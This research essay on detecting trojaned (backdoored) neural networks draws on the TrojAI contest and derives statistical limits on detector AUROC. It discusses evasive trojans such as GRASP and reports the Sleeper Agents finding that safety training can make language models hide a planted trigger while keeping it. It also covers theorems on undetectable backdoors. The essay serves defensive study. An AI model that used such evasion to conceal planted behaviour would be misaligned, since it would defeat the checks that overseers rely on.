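Natural weaknesses in clean networks also make evasion easier. A trojaned network can look suspicious and still be accepted if some clean networks look just as suspicious. A buyer who wants few false alarms has to accept those clean networks, and would then also accept a trojaned one with the same score.

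### How far the trojans imitated clean networks

The test team removed some crude differences between clean and trojaned networks by leaving out networks that were not accurate enough and often training trojaned networks to ignore incorrect triggers. But when it describes how it planted trojans in each round, it does not mention training any trojaned networks to imitate clean ones generally, as entrants to the evasive track did.

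The closest case is the November 2023 round on Android malware. To make the round difficult, the test team tried existing detectors on its trojans. The best one, which classified networks by their gradients, had an AUROC of 87% overall and 62% on the trojans it detected least well. In the round itself, SRI's detector reached 99%. ICSI's detector, based on weight statistics, also reached 99% in the second malware round, which appears from the order of the rounds to be the same one.

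Trojans that were difficult for one detector were easy for two others, much as in the contest's Final Round. The comparison is imperfect because SRI and ICSI had 120 labelled networks and may have faced a different mix of trojans. The test team also only checked how hard its trojans were to detect, which produces much weaker evasion than training a network to escape detection.

Indiana University researchers in the programme developed GRASP, a technique intended to hide trojans from trigger inversion. They reported that the trojans bypassed gradient-based detection and still worked against other defences. Reese and colleagues list no round built around GRASP and give no detection rates for it.

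Evasion can also arise by accident. *Sleeper Agents*, as summarised by Reese and colleagues, found that safety training failed to remove harmful behaviour planted in language models. Training the models against inputs designed to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their real trigger more precisely. The behaviour then appeared less often in tests, although the trojan remained.

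TrojAI's secret test sets contained new networks, but the same test team produced the training, test and holdout networks of a round, usually by the same method and with the same kinds of trigger. A high score therefore shows that a detector recognises new examples of a familiar kind of trojan. The tests across image rounds are closer to what a buyer would face, and detectors did much worse on them.

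Those tests also affect the choice of baseline for evasive trojans. A detector can fail on an unfamiliar network that nobody designed to fool it, so the ordinary trojans in the comparison need to be as unfamiliar to the detector as the evasive ones. TrojAI's public networks could supply some of them.

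## What a low detection score can prove

In the Final Round, the older detectors did little or no better than guessing, while two teams' detectors separated the same networks perfectly. This is possible because clean and trojaned networks can match on one measurement and differ completely on another.

Suppose every network has two measurable properties, a and b, each either 0 or 1. In clean networks a and b are always equal, and in trojaned networks they always differ. In each group, half the networks have a = 0 and half have a = 1.

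| Detector's score | Clean networks | Trojaned networks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 50% |
| b | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 50% |
| a + b | 0 or 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Size of the gap between a and b | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Three of the detectors have an AUROC of 50%, no better than chance, and the fourth is perfect. On the third detector, every trojaned network scores 1, while clean networks score 0 or 2 equally often. This gives an AUROC of 50%, but a user who rejected every network with a score of exactly 1 would catch all the trojans. An AUROC of 50% therefore does not even show that trojaned and clean networks have the same scores on that detector.

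### Total variation distance

To compare all possible detectors at once, we can treat the clean networks as one probability distribution, P, and the trojaned networks as another, Q. Each describes how likely a training process is to produce any particular network. The total variation distance between them is

d = the largest value of |Q(S) − P(S)|,

where S can be any set of networks. If d is 0, the distributions are identical. If d is 1, they do not overlap. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, give an equivalent description: d is the share of the probability in P that would have to change to make P the same as Q.

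Suppose that training can produce only four types of network, in these invented proportions:

| Type | Share of clean networks | Share of trojaned networks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 40% |

The set with the largest difference is C and D together, which contains 70% of the trojaned networks and 30% of the clean ones, so d is 0.4. A buyer who rejects those two types catches 70% of the trojans but also wrongly rejects 30% of the clean networks, and no other rule gives a wider gap between the two rates.

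### The limit on AUROC

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used d to derive an upper limit on any detector's AUROC. They were studying detectors of AI-written text, but their proof holds for any two distributions.

Take any detector and any cut-off. Let y be the share of trojaned networks that score at or above the cut-off, and x the share of clean ones. The networks that score at or above the cut-off form a set, so the two shares cannot differ by more than d:

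y ≤ x + d.

As the cut-off falls, x and y both rise from 0 to 1 and trace a curve inside a square with sides of length 1. AUROC is the area under this curve. The curve can never go above the line y = x + d, which cuts a triangle off the square's top left corner. The triangle has a right angle between two sides of length 1 − d, so its area is (1 − d)²/2, and

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − d)²/2.

The limit is 50% when d is 0 and 100% when d is 1. For the four types of network, d is 0.4 and the limit is 82%.

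Even the best detector may fall short of the limit. In the example, it ranks the types from A up to D by the ratio of their trojaned share to their clean share, and its AUROC is 75%. Sadasivan and colleagues showed how to build pairs of distributions for which the best detector does reach the limit. When d is 0.4, one such pair has 40% of trojaned networks unlike any clean network, 40% of clean networks unlike any trojaned one, and the remaining 60% of each group distributed identically.

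### What a measured score shows

Rearranging the inequality turns a measured AUROC, A, into a minimum value for d:

d ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − A)).

Here are the results for some of the contest's scores:

| Networks and detector | A | √(2(1 − A)) | Minimum d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection Track, Exness | 99.98% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Final Round, Exness | 99.7% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Evasive baseline, best of the three checks | 73.9% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
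| Final Round, Neural Cleanse | 60.3% | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Di Tang's evasive trojans, best of the three checks | 49.3% | 1.01 | none |

Exness's score in the Detection Track shows that the organisers' trojaned networks were almost entirely distinct from their clean ones. Some rule would catch, for instance, 99% of the trojans with 1% false alarms. The size of the difference does not show what caused it, and the causes could include a side effect of extra training.

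The 49.3% score gives no minimum because the formula's result is negative. Reversing the score gives 50.7% and a minimum of 0.007, which is too small to mean anything. The organisers published only the highest of the three scores, so another check could have scored far lower. A score of 30%, reversed to 70%, would give a minimum of about 0.23.

Every detector gives a minimum for d and none gives a maximum, so one strong detector can refute the claim that trojaned networks are indistinguishable from clean ones, but no number of weak detectors can establish it. A weak detector's minimum can be far below the true value. For the Final Round's networks, the Neural Cleanse score gives a minimum of about 0.11, and Exness's score raises it to 0.92.

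Measuring d directly would avoid this problem, but it would require the probability of every possible network, and these networks have up to millions of weights. Sadasivan and colleagues had a similar difficulty with text, so they sorted a language model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of sequences of words. Michel and Näf point out that this kind of simplification can lower the distance between two distributions but never raise it. Apart from sampling error, such an estimate is therefore also a lower bound on the true distance.

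### Sampling error with 500 networks a side

The Detection Track's test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, so the scores and the minimum distances calculated from them are subject to chance. The standard deviation of a measured AUROC is at most √(A(1 − A)/n), where A is the AUROC and n is the size of the smaller group. For Exness's 99.98%, this limit is 0.06 percentage points. An AUROC two standard deviations lower, 99.85%, would still give a minimum d of 0.95.

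If a detector with a fixed cut-off made no mistakes on 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, its true error rate on each group could still be as high as about 0.6%. The test would therefore show only that d is at least about 0.99, not that it is exactly 1.

Chance matters much more near 50%. With 500 networks a side, a detector that guesses will score above 51.8% about one time in six. Anyone who took a score of 51.8% at face value would conclude that d is at least 0.02, even if the two distributions were identical. Chance can also lower the score, so a detector with a true AUROC of 53% could score 50% in the test.

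Michel and Näf's method allows for this error. For a cut-off chosen in advance, it takes the share of trojaned networks above the cut-off, subtracts the share of clean ones, and then subtracts an allowance of 1.645 standard deviations of that difference. The result is a minimum for d at 95% confidence. With 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, the standard deviation is at most 0.032, so the allowance is at most about 0.05. If a detector flagged 60% of the trojaned networks and 50% of the clean ones, we could be 95% confident that d was at least about 0.05. If it flagged 54% and 50%, the result would be negative, so the minimum would be zero. Choosing the cut-off that looks best on the test networks requires a larger allowance.

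The choice of cut-off can decide whether a test finds a difference between two distributions. Michel and Näf generated 10,000 points from each of two distributions that were identical except that 1% of the second came from somewhere else. At a classifier's usual cut-off of 0.5, the two samples looked the same, with 4,879 points from the first and 4,850 from the second above it. At a cut-off of 0.7, the counts were 13 and 75, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Since d is at most 0.01 here, no detector could have an AUROC above 51%. If 1% of an attacker's networks stood out as much as those points, they would barely raise the AUROC, and a test set of 500 would contain only about five of them.

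### Several networks from one source

The limit on AUROC applies to a detector that judges one network at a time. A buyer with several networks from the same supplier may be able to do better. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the distance between two distributions approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows.

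Suppose d is 0.1 and a supplier's networks are either all clean or all trojaned. With one network, the best possible AUROC is 59.5%. With 20 networks, in the most favourable case, the distance between clean and trojaned batches is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, and the best possible AUROC is 99.3%.

Sadasivan and colleagues objected that independent samples are often unavailable. Sentences in one document depend on each other, and a teacher cannot ask a student for many essays to check one. Separately trained networks are closer to independent, but someone who downloads a single model has only one sample. The Final Round's teams had 1,000 networks, but half were clean and half trojaned, so they could not pool the evidence this way. Seeing them all could help a team find a good rule, but it could not raise the limit on how well any rule could work.

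### Finding the best detector

The distance d determines how well the best detector could do if it knew P and Q exactly. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, studied how well a detector can do without that knowledge. In their model, an attacker replaces some of the training data with poisoned samples. If the detector knows the distributions of both clean and poisoned samples, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the test with the fewest errors.

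A detector that does not know the attacker's distribution has no such guarantee. Pichler and colleagues proved that if there are infinitely many possible training samples, every such detector does no better than a random guess on some combination of clean data and attack. This is true even if the detector can read the training data and the clean and poisoned samples are almost entirely different. When the number of possible samples is finite, a large enough training set makes universal detection possible in principle. But for images the size of MNIST's, their formula requires more than 10⁹⁰⁰ training images for an error rate of 10%.

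This is a worst case, because the detector has to handle every possible clean dataset and every possible attack. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios, and a defender usually has some idea of what clean data and plausible triggers look like. Labelled examples also help, since they are samples from both P and Q. Detection Track teams had such examples, which may be why they found rules that the designers of the older detectors had not.

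### Running the best detector

A detector can also be well defined but impossible to run in practice. For example, a program that tested a million patterns a second would take more than a billion years to try every coloured 5 × 5 patch in a single position. But trigger inversion can sometimes find a working pattern in minutes, so one method being slow does not mean that every method must be.

Sadasivan and colleagues handle this with a computational version of total variation distance, which considers only the sets that an efficient program can recognise. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The same limit on AUROC then applies to every efficient detector. The computational distance can be much smaller than the original one. For example, text that a model generates from pseudorandom numbers is, in theory, almost perfectly separable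 from text generated from true randomness, but no efficient program can exploit the difference if the pseudorandom generator is good enough.

Exness's score counts against both kinds of indistinguishability, because its detector ran within the contest's time limits. A low score from a practical detector could mean either that the networks really are alike or that they differ in a way that is too hard to compute.

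### Why the existence proof does not settle the question

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, undetectable backdoors exist for certain simple models. "Undetectable" here means that no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from one trained normally noticeably better than guessing, so the theorem does not rule out a detector with unlimited computing time.

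The theorem also does not cover networks trained in the usual way, which start from random weights and have all of them adjusted over many steps of gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept for this reason, and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They also expect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their standard.

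*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that poisoning could provide cryptographic protection. Suppose an attacker influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The network has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggered. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant.

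Kaneko tested this on four language models, using up to 10,000 triggered examples. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models distinguished triggered inputs from others with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. When the rule was hard to learn, both stayed at about 50%, although the attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples.

Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule when the defender has examples of triggered inputs. A model-level detector has no such examples, and its task is to judge whether a network contains a trojan. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who change more than the labels, and entrants to the evasive track could train their networks however they liked. So neither theorem determines whether someone could make an ordinary trained network with a trojan that no practical detector would find.
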